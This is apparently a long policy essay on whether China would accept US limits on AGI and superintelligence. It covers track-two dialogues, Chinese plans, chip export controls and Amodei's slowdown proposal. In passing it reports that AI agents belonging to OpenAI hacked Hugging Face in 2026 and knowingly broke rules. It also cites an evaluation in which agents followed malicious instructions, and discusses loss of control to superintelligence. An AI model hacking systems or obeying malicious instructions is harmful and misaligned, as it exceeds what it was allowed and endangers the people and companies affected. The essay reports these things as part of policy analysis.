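People who attend 14 rounds of talks on cooperation probably believe in cooperation already, so their agreement is weak evidence of what generals or Politburo members think. Sun Chenghao, a fellow at the Tsinghua centre, calls the dialogues a supplementary channel that can build expert consensus and eventually support official talks. In 2024 Xi and Joe Biden agreed that humans should keep control of nuclear weapons. Sun thinks that understanding is a good foundation for more, but he doesn't claim that the unofficial talks produced it.

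Sun wants the two countries to see themselves as "co-risk bearers" as well as competitors, but he thinks a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems is unrealistic and that nuclear secrecy will make transparency hard to achieve soon. Another contributor, Qi Haotian, is more pessimistic, writing that neither side is willing or likely to appear weak in military AI. He thinks both want to use the technology to gain an advantage, not just to preserve the existing balance, which makes their rivalry worse than an ordinary security dilemma.

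### Would the Party trust its own controls?

After a trip to China in May 2023, Elon Musk said he had told the country's leaders that a superintelligence could take charge of China, and that he thought the warning "did resonate" (Chowdhury, *Elon Musk says he told China's leaders*). Tegmark later told CNBC that the Chinese side had reacted very strongly and that the country's first AI regulations had followed within a month. China's foreign ministry was not immediately available to comment.

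The timing is poor evidence that Musk changed anyone's mind. The Cyberspace Administration had been working on rules for algorithms since 2021, and it published a draft of its generative AI rules in April 2023, before his trip. Even if the leaders were alarmed, a strong reaction in a meeting does not mean they decided to give up a technology.

Mike Gallagher, then a Republican congressman, replied to Musk in Futurism's *Wake Up Sheeple*, predicting that the Party would use AI as an instrument of "total tech totalitarian control". A government that cares about control may want more powerful AI because it is useful for surveillance, censorship and propaganda.

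Gallagher and Tegmark could both be right. The Party could use controllable AI to watch its citizens while refusing to build a superintelligence that might replace it. Tegmark's plan would allow this, because a surveillance system can be a tool as he defines the term. But nobody knows exactly how capable AI can become before it can no longer be controlled. Each improvement would give the leadership a little more of the power it values, and a cautious official would have to argue for stopping before anything had gone wrong.

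Chinese leaders might also think loss of control is mainly an American problem. Lu Chuanying of Tongji University, another contributor to the Tsinghua report, says the United States concentrates on pushing a few companies' models as far as possible. He says China spreads AI through the economy under state coordination, which gives it advantages in "stability and controllability". An official who believed this could fear that careless American developers would lose control of a superintelligence, but worry little about China building one.

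Suppose, in the invented model, that the leaders of the trailing state think there is a 2 per cent chance of disaster if they win the race and a 40 per cent chance if their rival wins. Winning is then worth 94 to them and losing −116. With a 30 per cent chance of winning, they value the race at −53 and badly want an agreement. But if they could cheat without being caught, and were then certain to win, cheating would be worth 94. If their chance of winning an open race rose to 60 per cent, the race would be worth 10 and they would refuse the agreement.

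A government that is behind in AI may therefore still sign an agreement even if it is confident that it can control its own systems. But that confidence makes it less likely to comply, and more likely to lose interest in the agreement as it catches up. The United States would have the same problem if its leaders thought that only Chinese laboratories were careless.

China's leaders could lose power to a rival as well as to AI. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI rather than fall behind a rival. The three compare this to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". Chinese leaders who believed that an American superintelligence would end Party rule could make the same choice.

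### Whether the scientists speak for the leaders

Tegmark told Sanders that he expects the two governments' incentives to align once their national security officials understand the danger. This is a significant concession, because it implies that many of those officials don't understand it yet. Rendall and colleagues likewise think that policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. Experts are divided. In a 2023 survey they cite, 40 per cent of AI researchers thought there was at least an even chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043.

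The best evidence of official priorities below the top leadership comes from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, the industry ministry's research arm. In November 2025 it published a report on AI safety, which Concordia AI summarised in its newsletter, AI Safety in China. The academy ranked risks by severity, likelihood and the maturity of the technology. It concluded that losing control of AGI would be extremely severe but was unlikely in the near term, and gave that risk a "medium-low" priority, below leaks of data from chatbots.

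In late 2025 the academy, a research body close to the government, took loss of control seriously but did not treat it as urgent. It recommended long-term monitoring and technical preparation. Its ranking predates the summer of 2026, when AI agents belonging to the American company OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Rendall and colleagues cite that incident as evidence that AI systems already knowingly break rules. Chinese officials may have raised their estimates of the risk since then.

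Lu writes that China's strategic documents do not explicitly use the concept of AGI. That supports the claim that Beijing isn't racing towards AGI, but it also weakens the claim that Beijing fears it, since governments usually name the dangers that worry them most.

The scientists do have access to policymakers. Xue chairs China's national expert committee on AI governance, and Zeng is a member. Xue says the committee drew up the principles that guided later policy. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh also led a report for the World Internet Conference in November 2025, in which about 40 experts warned that AI could threaten human survival. They proposed international emergency procedures, including suspending dangerous experiments and halting model releases. These proposals are much closer to an agreement on limits than anything in the official statements MIRI collected.

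Concordia AI thinks the report could influence China's main AI regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, because the agency organises that conference. But the official summaries of the opening and plenary sessions barely mentioned AI and did not discuss its safety. Concordia concluded that experts were still driving the discussion of extreme risks and the top leaders had not yet taken it up. If a crisis made those leaders look for advice, the scientists would be well placed to give it, but their access to officials does not yet mean they influence what officials do.

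### Calls for restraint that cost nothing

A sceptic can accept that Chinese officials voice alarm about AI and still doubt that they mean it. One contributor to an online discussion, *What are the arguments that support China building AGI*, calls China's talk of restraint "sour grapes". On this view, China has no significant AI to deploy, so its leaders lose nothing by praising caution and gain a good reputation abroad.

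This objection was stronger when China was further behind. In August 2026, Xiao wrote that China was no longer merely catching up and had become one of the world's leading AI powers, citing Kimi K3, a new open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. China would now give up more by accepting restraint, and Xi was still warning about loss of control that July. But he did not offer to stop, so his warnings still didn't require China to give up anything.

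China's sincerity may also matter less than the sceptic thinks. China could sign the agreement the Americans wanted because it expected to lose the race, whatever Xi believes about extinction. Sincerity would matter more afterwards. A government that had signed out of weakness might leave once it felt strong, but fear of losing control of AI would give it a reason to stay.

### An offer Washington has not made

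Beijing can call for restraint without committing itself to anything as long as nobody accepts. If an American president proposed verified limits on both countries, Beijing would have to agree, bargain or refuse, and any of these would reveal more than another speech. Krueger told the Sanders panel that nobody had tried this. He blamed the failure to cooperate on a lack of interest and will, and complained that Americans treat the race as inevitable even though they have never asked China to stop.

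The reaction to the panel suggests why an American president might hesitate. According to Pekingnology, Fox News reported that Sanders was drawing scrutiny for "cozying up" to Chinese officials, and a Washington Post editorial called his hopes for cooperation a dangerous fantasy. Treasury Secretary Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any country other than the United States set the global standard.

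Beijing's failure to sign limits therefore can't refute the claim that it would accept a serious offer. But Beijing could have proposed limits itself. Tegmark's version of the argument also implies that if China's leaders believed they were in a suicide race, they would already be stopping their own companies from building AGI, whether or not the US made an offer.

There is little sign that fear of losing control has led Beijing to stop its own companies from pursuing AGI. Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, has proposed giving the State Council the power to suspend the development of AI that might threaten human survival. But Concordia AI reported in late 2025 that China's legislature was not treating a comprehensive AI law as urgent, and Zhou acknowledged that legal experts disagreed about whether the country needed one. Lu describes cultivating AGI-related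 capabilities as part of China's industrial policy. Chinese leaders may think that their companies are still too far from AGI for a ban to matter. In that case, their fear of losing control could grow as those companies improve, but they would also have more to lose by stopping them.

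## The view that fear of falling behind makes Beijing race

Many American officials and technology executives expect China to race. They think Xi and his colleagues may worry about losing control of AI, but worry far more about an American victory, and so will pursue AGI and superintelligence whatever they say about safety. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that in 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a crash programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. Anyone who holds this view will see little point in offering limits, since they would expect Beijing to refuse them or cheat.

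### Why an American lead might be intolerable

The argument starts with China's modern history. Between 1839, when the First Opium War began, and the Communist victory in 1949, countries with better weapons repeatedly defeated China, seized territory and forced it to trade on their terms. The Party calls this period the "century of humiliation", and Chinese leaders have long repeated the saying that a backward country will take a beating. Leaders who believe it would not want the United States to be the only country with a superintelligence, even if the Americans sounded friendly.

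A similar outlook appears in the 15th Five-Year Plan, which China's legislature adopted in March 2026 to guide policy until 2030. In EUCLERA's English translation, *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan*, the government warns of growing threats from "hegemony and power politics" and says rivalry between major countries is more intense than ever. It wants China to secure the "strategic initiative in fierce international competition". These passages concern the whole economy, but the plan lists AI first among frontier technologies, ahead of quantum computing and fusion, according to *Red Lines* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security in Washington. The plan's military policy prioritises "intelligentised" warfare, with an emphasis on AI and autonomous systems, according to the defence publisher Janes.

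At a CNAS event in spring 2025, Harry Krejsa of Carnegie Mellon University said that if he were Xi and heard American companies predicting that AI would transform the economy, he would find even a slim American lead "nearly intolerable". He asked why it had not done more to destabilise relations between the two countries.

One answer is that Beijing has not yet taken the predictions seriously. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that the Party would eventually take AGI seriously. If he is right, a lack of racing today is weak evidence of what China will do once its leaders see AGI coming.

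Will Rinehart's *China's AI Strategy: Adoption Over AGI* (2025), written for the American Enterprise Institute, argues instead that Chinese policymakers want to put AI to work throughout the economy as fast as possible and care much less about who builds AGI. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, agree in *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* (The Wire China, September 2025). They say most of China's influential policy advisers doubt that AGI is imminent and regard today's methods as promising but probably not enough to reach it. By their account, the top leaders had not made AGI a national target, and it was unclear whether those leaders even wanted it.

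### Two readings of the same plans

The most detailed case that Beijing is already pursuing AGI is *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, published in October 2025 by the Jamestown Foundation, an American research organisation. The paper traces the goal from the national AI plan of 2017, through local experiments that began in 2020, to the "AI Plus" plan that the State Council issued in August 2025. Other analysts have read many of the same documents and reached the opposite conclusion.

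| | Wording that fits a race | Wording that fits adoption first |
|---|---|---|
| Xi to the Politburo, October 2018 | AI will help China win the initiative in global technological competition | AI will upgrade industry and raise productivity |
| Xi to the Politburo, April 2025 | China must "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage" | Development should be "application-oriented" |
| AI Plus plan, August 2025 | AI agents and large models throughout the economy, with milestones for 2027, 2030 and 2035 | No mention of AGI or superintelligence |
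| 15th Five-Year Plan, March 2026 | "Exploring pathways towards AGI development" | Productive uses of AI, with general and industry-specific models side by side |

Jamestown's earliest evidence is the 2017 plan, in which the government listed mathematical models and theory for *tongyong rengong zhineng* (通用人工智能) as a research subject. This is the usual Chinese term for AGI, but Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* points out that it translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence". A planner in 2017 could have meant software that handles many tasks reasonably well. Jamestown says that national policy did not mention AGI by name in 2017 and 2018, although the phrase it quotes from the plan contains the term. The wording is weak evidence that Beijing wanted human-level AI, and even weaker evidence that it wanted superintelligence.

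Jamestown and Rinehart both rely on the April 2025 Politburo session. Jamestown emphasises Xi's call to win the advantage, while Rinehart emphasises the state broadcaster's headline about applications. Xi evidently saw no conflict between the two aims. Jamestown argues that they are compatible because adoption brings in money and public support, while frontier research frees China from dependence on foreign technology. This is plausible, but it also lets Jamestown count almost any measure to spread AI as part of a drive for AGI. For example, Jamestown says the State Council "effectively" made applied AGI a national benchmark in the AI Plus plan, although the plan never mentions AGI.

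The 15th Five-Year Plan does mention AGI. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), this was the term's first appearance in a major national policy document since a brief mention at a Politburo session in 2023. Concordia thinks the phrase "exploring pathways" implies neither an early date nor confidence in any particular method. It also says the previous plan, for 2021 to 2025, treated AI mainly as a field of frontier research, while the new one puts more weight on using AI in industry. If the leadership had become convinced during those five years that AGI would decide the contest with America, the emphasis would probably have shifted towards frontier research instead.

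The government has a target date for spreading AI through the economy but no comparable date for AGI. AI Plus aims to integrate AI into 90 per cent of the economy by 2030, according to The Star's *China’s five-year plan emphasises ‘orderly’ AI development amid global tech volatility* (2026), and the head of the planning commission expects AI-related industries to produce more than 10 trillion yuan a year by then. Caixin's *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026) calls the plan's tone on AI "remarkably subdued", considering that Chinese developers had made seven of the world's 28 top-ranked language models.

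The plans are good evidence that Beijing is not sprinting towards superintelligence, but they don't show that it would accept being far behind in AI. Some analysts infer from all this that Beijing sees AI as something like electricity, not as a weapon that could settle a war. Transformer cites an article in which the planning commission compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. But steam power is a troubling precedent for China, because British steamships helped win the First Opium War. A technology can be useful everywhere and still decide which countries dominate the others. Arcesati, in *China's next five-year bet on AI*, writes that Beijing regards AI as unlike any other general-purpose technology.

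### State institutes and other routes to AGI

China could be pursuing AGI by methods that Americans tend to overlook. *Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes state-funded institutes that doubt larger language models will be enough to reach AGI. Zhu Songchun, who directs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, thinks AI must be "embodied" to become general, meaning that it must act in a real or simulated environment and learn from the results, as people do, instead of absorbing text from the internet.

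Zhu and his colleagues are trying this in Wuhan, a city in central China with large computing centres. An institute there, run by Peking University, has built a "large-scale social simulator", which combines data on individuals, groups and public services. In March 2025 one of Zhu's laboratory heads said it could model a society of millions of people and predict the long-term effects of different policies. Its creators want to use it to manage the city, including by monitoring people's movements. Separately, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Huawei have been supplying AI to Wuhan's industries through what they call a general AI platform. The CSET researchers say the developers hope AI will improve through contact with the people and businesses it serves, and that this will eventually produce AGI.

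The study shows that parts of the Chinese state want AGI and are funding research into it. The National Natural Science Foundation, the main public funder of basic research, had a guide to AGI projects for 2025. Hannas and his co-authors go further and say that DeepSeek's success confirmed a race to AGI between the two countries, with the Chinese government among those pursuing it. Their note cites DeepSeek's description of its own goal and CSET's earlier work on Chinese institutions that study AGI. Neither shows that the Politburo is in a hurry. Governments often fund research that may take decades to produce results, as Beijing does with fusion.

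The Wuhan projects also fit the adoption-first reading well, since the institutes hope to reach AGI by using AI in factories and public services. If that worked, China could reach AGI without organising a race to it. An agreement that limited only the largest training runs might not catch such a project in time.

### What Chinese companies want and build

Some Chinese executives speak about superintelligence as openly as American ones do. In September 2025 Wu Yongming, the chief executive of Alibaba, called AGI a certainty and said the ultimate goal was artificial superintelligence. DeepSeek says it is dedicated to making AGI a reality, and the head of Zhipu, another leading developer, has expressed a similar ambition.

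How much this reveals about Beijing depends on how closely the state directs its companies. CNAS argues that the Party removes the boundaries between the state, the military and private business. Alibaba would certainly have to obey an order from the Standing Committee, but Beijing can tolerate a company's aim without sharing it. Wu also has a commercial reason to promote AGI, because Alibaba sells the computing power that other companies would use to pursue it.

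CNAS describes a burst of releases by Chinese companies around the lunar new year in February 2026. Zhipu launched GLM-5, a model with 744 billion parameters that works with Huawei chips and came just behind leading American models on popular coding tests. Moonshot, ByteDance and Alibaba released upgraded systems within weeks. At the same time, the big internet companies competed for users by building their chatbots into online shopping, holiday gifts of money and the state broadcaster's gala. Tencent's chatbot passed 50 million daily users. In March, millions of people connected OpenClaw, an open-source agent program, to Chinese models, and every major technology company launched its own version within days.

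This was a fierce race, but largely among Chinese companies and for customers. Many of the models were also open-weight, which is hard to reconcile with a bid for decisive advantage, because a state that expected its best AI to disarm its rivals would be foolish to let them download it. Beijing may instead like open-weight models as a way to gain influence over many years, since CNAS warns that countries that rely on them will become dependent on China. If Chinese companies began to withhold their strongest models, the evidence against a bid for decisive advantage would be weaker, although the companies might only want to charge for them.

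American officials and companies have also accused several Chinese laboratories of distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China Bulletin* (2026) lists Moonshot, MiniMax and Zhipu among the accused. Distillation is a cheap way to follow closely, but a company that relies on it will struggle to overtake the model it copies. The commission also notes that Chinese leaders have pressed companies to use domestic hardware. That pressure makes sense if Beijing wants long-term self-reliance. If it believed the race would end within two or three years, it would more likely tell its laboratories to use the best chips they could find.

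Parts of CNAS's report support a different claim from the one made by Americans who favor racing. CNAS argues that Chinese models already threaten the United States by helping with cyberattacks, censorship and espionage, none of which requires AGI. It cites an American government evaluation in which agents running on DeepSeek's models were 12 times more likely than those running on American models to follow malicious instructions. CNAS even objects to talk of an "AI race", because ranking the two countries doesn't show whether a particular model is dangerous.

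### Money and computing power

American companies have spent far more than Chinese ones. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion by spring 2026, including its stock market listing, whereas Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, according to Transformer. This comparison makes the adoption-first case look slightly stronger than it is, because Zhipu is small and companies such as Alibaba and Tencent can pay for their own research. There is also state money. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites an announcement by the state-controlled Bank of China of one trillion yuan (about $140 billion) in investment. Even so, American companies have been investing hundreds of billions of dollars in data centres.

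The gap in computing power is also large. The CSET study cites a projection that Wuhan, which had more computing capacity than any other Chinese city, would reach 30 exaflops, or 30 quintillion calculations a second, in 2025. If that figure refers to the kind of arithmetic usually used to train AI, it equals roughly 30,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. American companies were already building single clusters with more than 100,000.

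China's intentions are best judged by how it uses the chips it has. Transformer reports no concerted effort by the government to centralise computing power. It considers such centralisation necessary for any serious state programme to build AGI by scaling up current models. The Wire China essay likewise found no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project. A secret one is conceivable, but it would probably need a large share of the country's scarce advanced chips, and the companies that lost them would notice.

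China may be holding back only because it lacks the means to race. Kwan Yee Ng, of Concordia AI, told Transformer that betting everything on scale would make no sense for Chinese laboratories, which have fewer advanced chips and less capital. Beijing's preference for adoption might therefore last only as long as those shortages do. This is the biggest weakness in the adoption-first argument, because a government that wanted superintelligence but could not yet race for it would behave in much the same way. It would build up its chip industry, train engineers and spread AI through the economy while it waited.

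### Who gains from the story of a race

In his essay "The Most Dangerous Fiction", Ó hÉigeartaigh argues that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win, and that the stronger versions of the race narrative circulate almost only in the West. He says the real race to AGI is among companies based mostly in the United States.

Those companies have often invoked China to argue for what they want from government. Transformer reports that Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, warned American intelligence officials in 2017 of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said his company would need billions of dollars of public money to keep up. One official later decided it was a sales pitch. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that a Californian bill on safety testing would give China the lead. OpenAI's proposals for the Trump administration's AI Action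 Plan mentioned China more than 30 times, in support of requests ranging from faster data-centre construction to looser copyright rules. The AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* calls the idea of an arms race "a critical asset for US AI firms", because it wins them government support.

Altman's warning about a Chinese crash programme could have been true even though he was lobbying, since OpenAI would have had the same reason to tell officials about a real one. His motive is still a reason to ask for better evidence, and no such programme has come to light in the nine years since he made the claim.

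The sceptics' publications are also not fully independent of one another. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote "The Most Dangerous Fiction", co-wrote the Wire China essay, and co-authored the research behind Transformer's article. Transformer discloses that its main funder, Coefficient Giving, used to support some of the organisations that shaped the Biden administration's policy of restricting China's access to chips. Rinehart and Concordia AI give the sceptics more independent support, at least on what Beijing's plans emphasise.

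Part of the dispute is about what the race is for. Many officials under Biden thought the first country to reach AGI would gain lasting dominance. Several of Trump's advisers rejected the idea that AGI was near, and David Sacks, then his AI adviser, defined victory as a world that runs on American technology. China is plainly competing to have the world use its own technology, and its cheap open-weight models are doing well. This does not mean that China is racing to superintelligence, but politicians can confuse the two claims because the same words can describe both.

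### What each reading means for an agreement

If Beijing is racing because it fears defeat, an agreement may still be possible. In the invented model, suppose the trailing state's leaders think a rival's win would cost them 100 instead of 60. With a 30 per cent chance of winning, the race is worth −40 to them even if AI is perfectly controllable, so they should want a reliable agreement more than before. The racing view can explain why they would refuse one only with a further assumption, such as that they expect to win or expect the Americans to cheat.

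They might also think an agreement would make the American lead permanent. If they rate the harm of being stuck in second place at 90, almost as bad as losing the race, they will race unless they think the chance of losing control is above about 31 per cent. If they rate it at 50, the threshold falls to about 6 per cent. Krejsa's phrase "nearly intolerable" describes the American lead itself, not just its possible consequences. Leaders who felt that way would reject a freeze even if they were quite afraid of AI. They might accept a ceiling that both countries could eventually reach, which would let China catch up but require the United States to agree to give up its lead.

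If the adoption-first reading is right, a ban on superintelligence would do little harm to Beijing's plans, but limits on chips or data centres would threaten the 2030 targets, because factories, hospitals and local governments need a great deal of computing power to run AI. Chinese negotiators would probably prefer rules that covered the training of the most advanced models and left everyday use alone. Leaders who thought AGI was decades away might see no reason to admit foreign inspectors to guard against it, and could easily suspect that the Americans were using a remote danger to slow China's economy.

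Risk management would be possible on either reading, provided that it didn't force a racing state to slow down or reveal its secrets.

### Could the fear create the race?

Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the race story dangerous because it could come true. Rendall and colleagues share this worry, as do others who study the rivalry. In The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, Paul Triolo says that winner-takes-all thinking has taken hold in Washington and that it raises the risk of conflict, possibly over Taiwan.

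American talk of a race could push Beijing to race by weakening the people in China who argue for caution. Samm Sacks, of the think tank New America, was at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025 when the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant in one meeting complained that this made things very difficult for those in China trying to promote safety measures. American behaviour is also evidence about AI, so Chinese officials who doubt that AGI is near might change their minds if the United States started a Manhattan Project to build it.

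So far there is little evidence that Beijing has responded by racing. The Five-Year Plan came out eight months after the Action Plan, and Concordia AI found that many of its passages on AI repeated the earlier AI Plus plan almost word for word. Its cautious reference to AGI was new, but is hardly a sign that the government had decided to race. China has reportedly told its leading AI experts to avoid travelling to the United States, which might be an early sign of arms-race secrecy or just ordinary worry about espionage and arrests. The Five-Year Plan also predates Amodei's warnings and the American government's adoption of the name "Super Intelligence", so it can't show how Beijing reacted to either.

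Believers in the racing view can reply that the two possible mistakes are not equally bad. If the United States prepares for a race that China isn't running, it wastes money and takes some extra risks. If it relaxes while China races, it might lose everything. But this leaves out most of the harm from the first mistake, which could include provoking the race and losing control of a superintelligence that nobody else was about to build. The United States also has choices besides racing and relaxing. It could watch China's laboratories closely while offering an agreement.

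### Evidence that would separate the readings

The most useful test would come if China obtained many more advanced chips, whether from its own factories or from abroad. If Beijing mainly wants adoption, most of the chips should go to running AI for businesses and the public. If it has been waiting for a chance to race, the government should start concentrating them in a few enormous clusters to train frontier models, even if that leaves fewer for ordinary users. Outsiders could observe some of this through satellite images, electricity use and complaints from companies that could no longer get chips.

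A change in official language would be another clue. AI Plus has milestones for 2027, and the accompanying documents will show whether "exploring pathways" to AGI has become a target with a date, a budget and a responsible ministry. A sudden drop in publications by leading researchers would also be worrying, as would a decision to keep the strongest models out of public view.

If Washington proposed a verified ban on superintelligence that left China free to catch up in everything else, Beijing's response could also help test the racing view. If Beijing refused terms that it believed the United States would keep, the view would become much more credible, because a government that cared mainly about adoption would have little to lose from such a ban. Acceptance would not settle the question, because a government that feared losing the race would also have good reason to sign.

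## Whether American chip restrictions bring Beijing to the table or drive it away

The United States controls much of China's supply of advanced chips, so it has some power over how fast Chinese AI improves. Supporters of chip restrictions think the United States could eventually use this power to persuade Beijing to accept limits on AI. The Chinese government calls the restrictions containment and distrusts safety proposals that include them.

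### Negotiating from strength

In *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays published in June 2024, Aschenbrenner argued for a secure American lead. He wrote that developers a year or two ahead could stop to fix safety problems, while those only a month or two ahead would have to press on. He thought an early treaty was fanciful because a country that broke it could gain so much. But once the United States was clearly going to win, he expected Beijing to see that it had to negotiate. Washington could then promise not to interfere in China's affairs and to share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, Beijing would accept rules on safety and on the spread of the technology.

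In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) also relies on an American lead, but he wants to start slowing down now. He says AI has advanced much faster since about the summer of 2026 because it increasingly helps to build its successors, and that the attack on Hugging Face showed how badly a swarm of agents could behave. By "pacing" he means that companies would keep training models but take long enough over each one to make it safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had.

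His plan has three steps. First, companies would give evaluators much the same access as employees, as some banks do with government supervisors. Anthropic committed to this immediately. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with help from their governments where the law made this difficult. Third, democratic governments would seek whatever agreement they could reach with authoritarian ones.

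Alongside this, Amodei asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres abroad, as Stan (2026) reported in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. According to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*, he also wanted to stop companies in authoritarian countries from distilling American models without permission, and urged democracies to keep their lead "as large as possible".

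These measures address a weakness in his plan. He told CBS News that his "toughest dilemma" was what would happen if China chose not to slow down, according to NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"*. A large enough lead would let American companies spend an extra year on safety and still finish first.

Anthropic also values the lead for its own sake. In its scenarios for 2028, Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in AI to shape the rules that govern it. Chhabra (2025), who works on the company's national security policy, told a Senate committee that the Biden administration had acted too slowly to extend America's lead. A government that wants to keep its lead indefinitely has little to offer a rival in exchange for restraint.

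### Beijing's reply

A Global Times editorial on 13 September, the day after Amodei's essay appeared, said he wanted to "strangle" China's development first and negotiate a slowdown afterwards, according to ABC Color's *Medio oficial chino acusa a EE. UU* (2026). The editorial's examples of this hidden agenda were the ban on selling chips and machinery, the campaign against distillation, and tighter security to prevent the theft of model weights, the parameters that hold what a model has learned. It called the plan a "Cold War playbook".

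The editorial is roughly right about the order, since Amodei lists agreement with China last. But he wrote that the steps need not happen strictly in that order, and he also asked American companies to slow down. Protecting model weights is weak evidence of containment, because any company would want to prevent the theft of its most valuable product.

Global Times also warned that excluding China would increase the risk of losing control of AI. This could be true if Chinese laboratories had to rediscover safety methods that American laboratories already knew, or took more risks because they felt threatened. The warning could also be a convenient argument for lifting the restrictions.

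The government itself replied on 14 September, when foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that everyone should work together on AI and that "vicious competition" would disrupt its governance, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China’s AI development*. He did not say whether China would accept a slower pace, so his reply is poor evidence that Beijing opposes slowing down, although it shows that Beijing disliked the terms.

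The commerce ministry was harsher, calling the essay further proof that the United States sought "technological hegemony in AI". Stan observed that the ministry treated a chief executive's blog post as if it were White House policy. Trump had rejected Amodei's proposed slowdown, though the two men agreed that China must not catch up. From Beijing's point of view, the American president had refused to restrain American companies but shared the essay's aim of restraining Chinese ones.

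Global Times also interviewed three Chinese researchers. Xiang Ligang, who comments on telecommunications policy, said Amodei admitted that pacing would need China's cooperation but was openly trying to widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. Liu Shaoshan, who directs research on embodied AI in Shenzhen, said that once people describe AI as deciding national security and the future of civilisation, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure".

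A Fudan University analysis had already looked for commercial and political motives in Amodei's earlier essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June. Anthropic stands to gain if Chinese competitors have fewer chips and cannot copy its models, but that does not make the policy wrong.

### Equal rights to develop

These complaints reflect a principle Beijing has stated for years. Xi announced China's Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023, a day after the United States tightened its chip restrictions. The initiative says all countries, whatever their size, strength or social system, should have equal rights to develop and use AI. It also opposes "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply of AI technology, and calls for AI to remain under human control.

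Xiao, a scholar, made a similar argument in China Daily. She contrasted the view that AI is a strategic asset, with access limited through export controls and alliances, with the view that it is a global public good. She wrote that China takes the second view and that developed and developing countries should have an equal voice in making the rules.

Equal rights could mean several things in a treaty. Beijing might accept a ceiling that applied to everyone if it could import the chips to reach it, or it might insist on catching up before accepting any ceiling. The principle is also useful to a country that is behind, so Beijing's commitment to it will be easier to judge if China ever has the best models and must decide whether to share them.

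### What Washington did, and what Beijing did next

The Biden administration aimed to keep as large a lead as possible in certain technologies, especially the most advanced chips, according to a speaker at a Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) media briefing. Trump has been less consistent. He tightened some restrictions but also let Nvidia sell China its H200, a powerful chip but no longer its best, with the American government taking a 25 per cent cut, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic boss Dario Amodei slams Trump over ‘crazy’ decision* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared such sales to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea in Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026).

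| Date | American measure | Beijing's next steps |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Restricted advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment | Complained to the World Trade Organization in December |
| October 2023 | Closed a loophole for slightly weaker Nvidia chips | Required licences to export graphite; agreed to AI talks a month later |
| December 2024 | Restricted high-bandwidth memory and blacklisted about 140 companies | Banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States the next day |
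| September 2025 | Extended restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies | Announced broad controls on rare earths; both sides suspended these measures in a truce |
| December 2025 | Announced that Nvidia could sell H200 chips | Avoided the chips to help its own industry |
| November 2026 | Restricted remote access to chips abroad | Threatened countermeasures, then welcomed Trump warmly |

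Beijing has usually retaliated through trade, where it has power of its own. China dominates the processing of rare earths, metals that go into magnets, missiles and drones. Kyle Chan of Brookings told NDTV that Washington had to be careful because of this, and that American data centres also depended on many Chinese components.

American chip restrictions have not stopped Beijing from talking about AI. It agreed to official talks in November 2023, a month after the United States tightened the restrictions, and promised Trump more cooperation on AI in November 2026, a few days after they were tightened again. China does sometimes break off talks in protest, as it did in July 2024 when it suspended nuclear arms control discussions over US weapons sales to Taiwan, but chip restrictions have evidently not provoked the same reaction.

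The chip restrictions have made talks harder. At the first official AI dialogue, in Geneva in May 2024, the Chinese delegation used part of the meeting to protest against American restrictions. After four years of pressure, Beijing had not publicly offered to limit its own AI in return for relief. Each side of the argument can therefore point to a prediction the other got wrong, because the restrictions have neither ended cooperation nor produced a bargain.

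Beijing's response to the latest rule was especially restrained. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the investment bank Natixis, told The Straits Times that officials in Beijing blamed the rule on divisions within Trump's administration and saw him as their best hope of preventing further curbs. The warm welcome in Shenzhen may therefore show that the pressure worked. But Beijing seemed to want relief from the restrictions, and it showed no sign of accepting limits on AI in return. Zhu Feng of Nanjing University thought the summit would not change America's choice to compete.

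### How large the lead is

Two estimates suggest a very large American lead in computing power. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026), an opinion article, gives the United States about 75 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity and China 15 per cent, or five to one. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts the ratio at ten to one and says it is growing.

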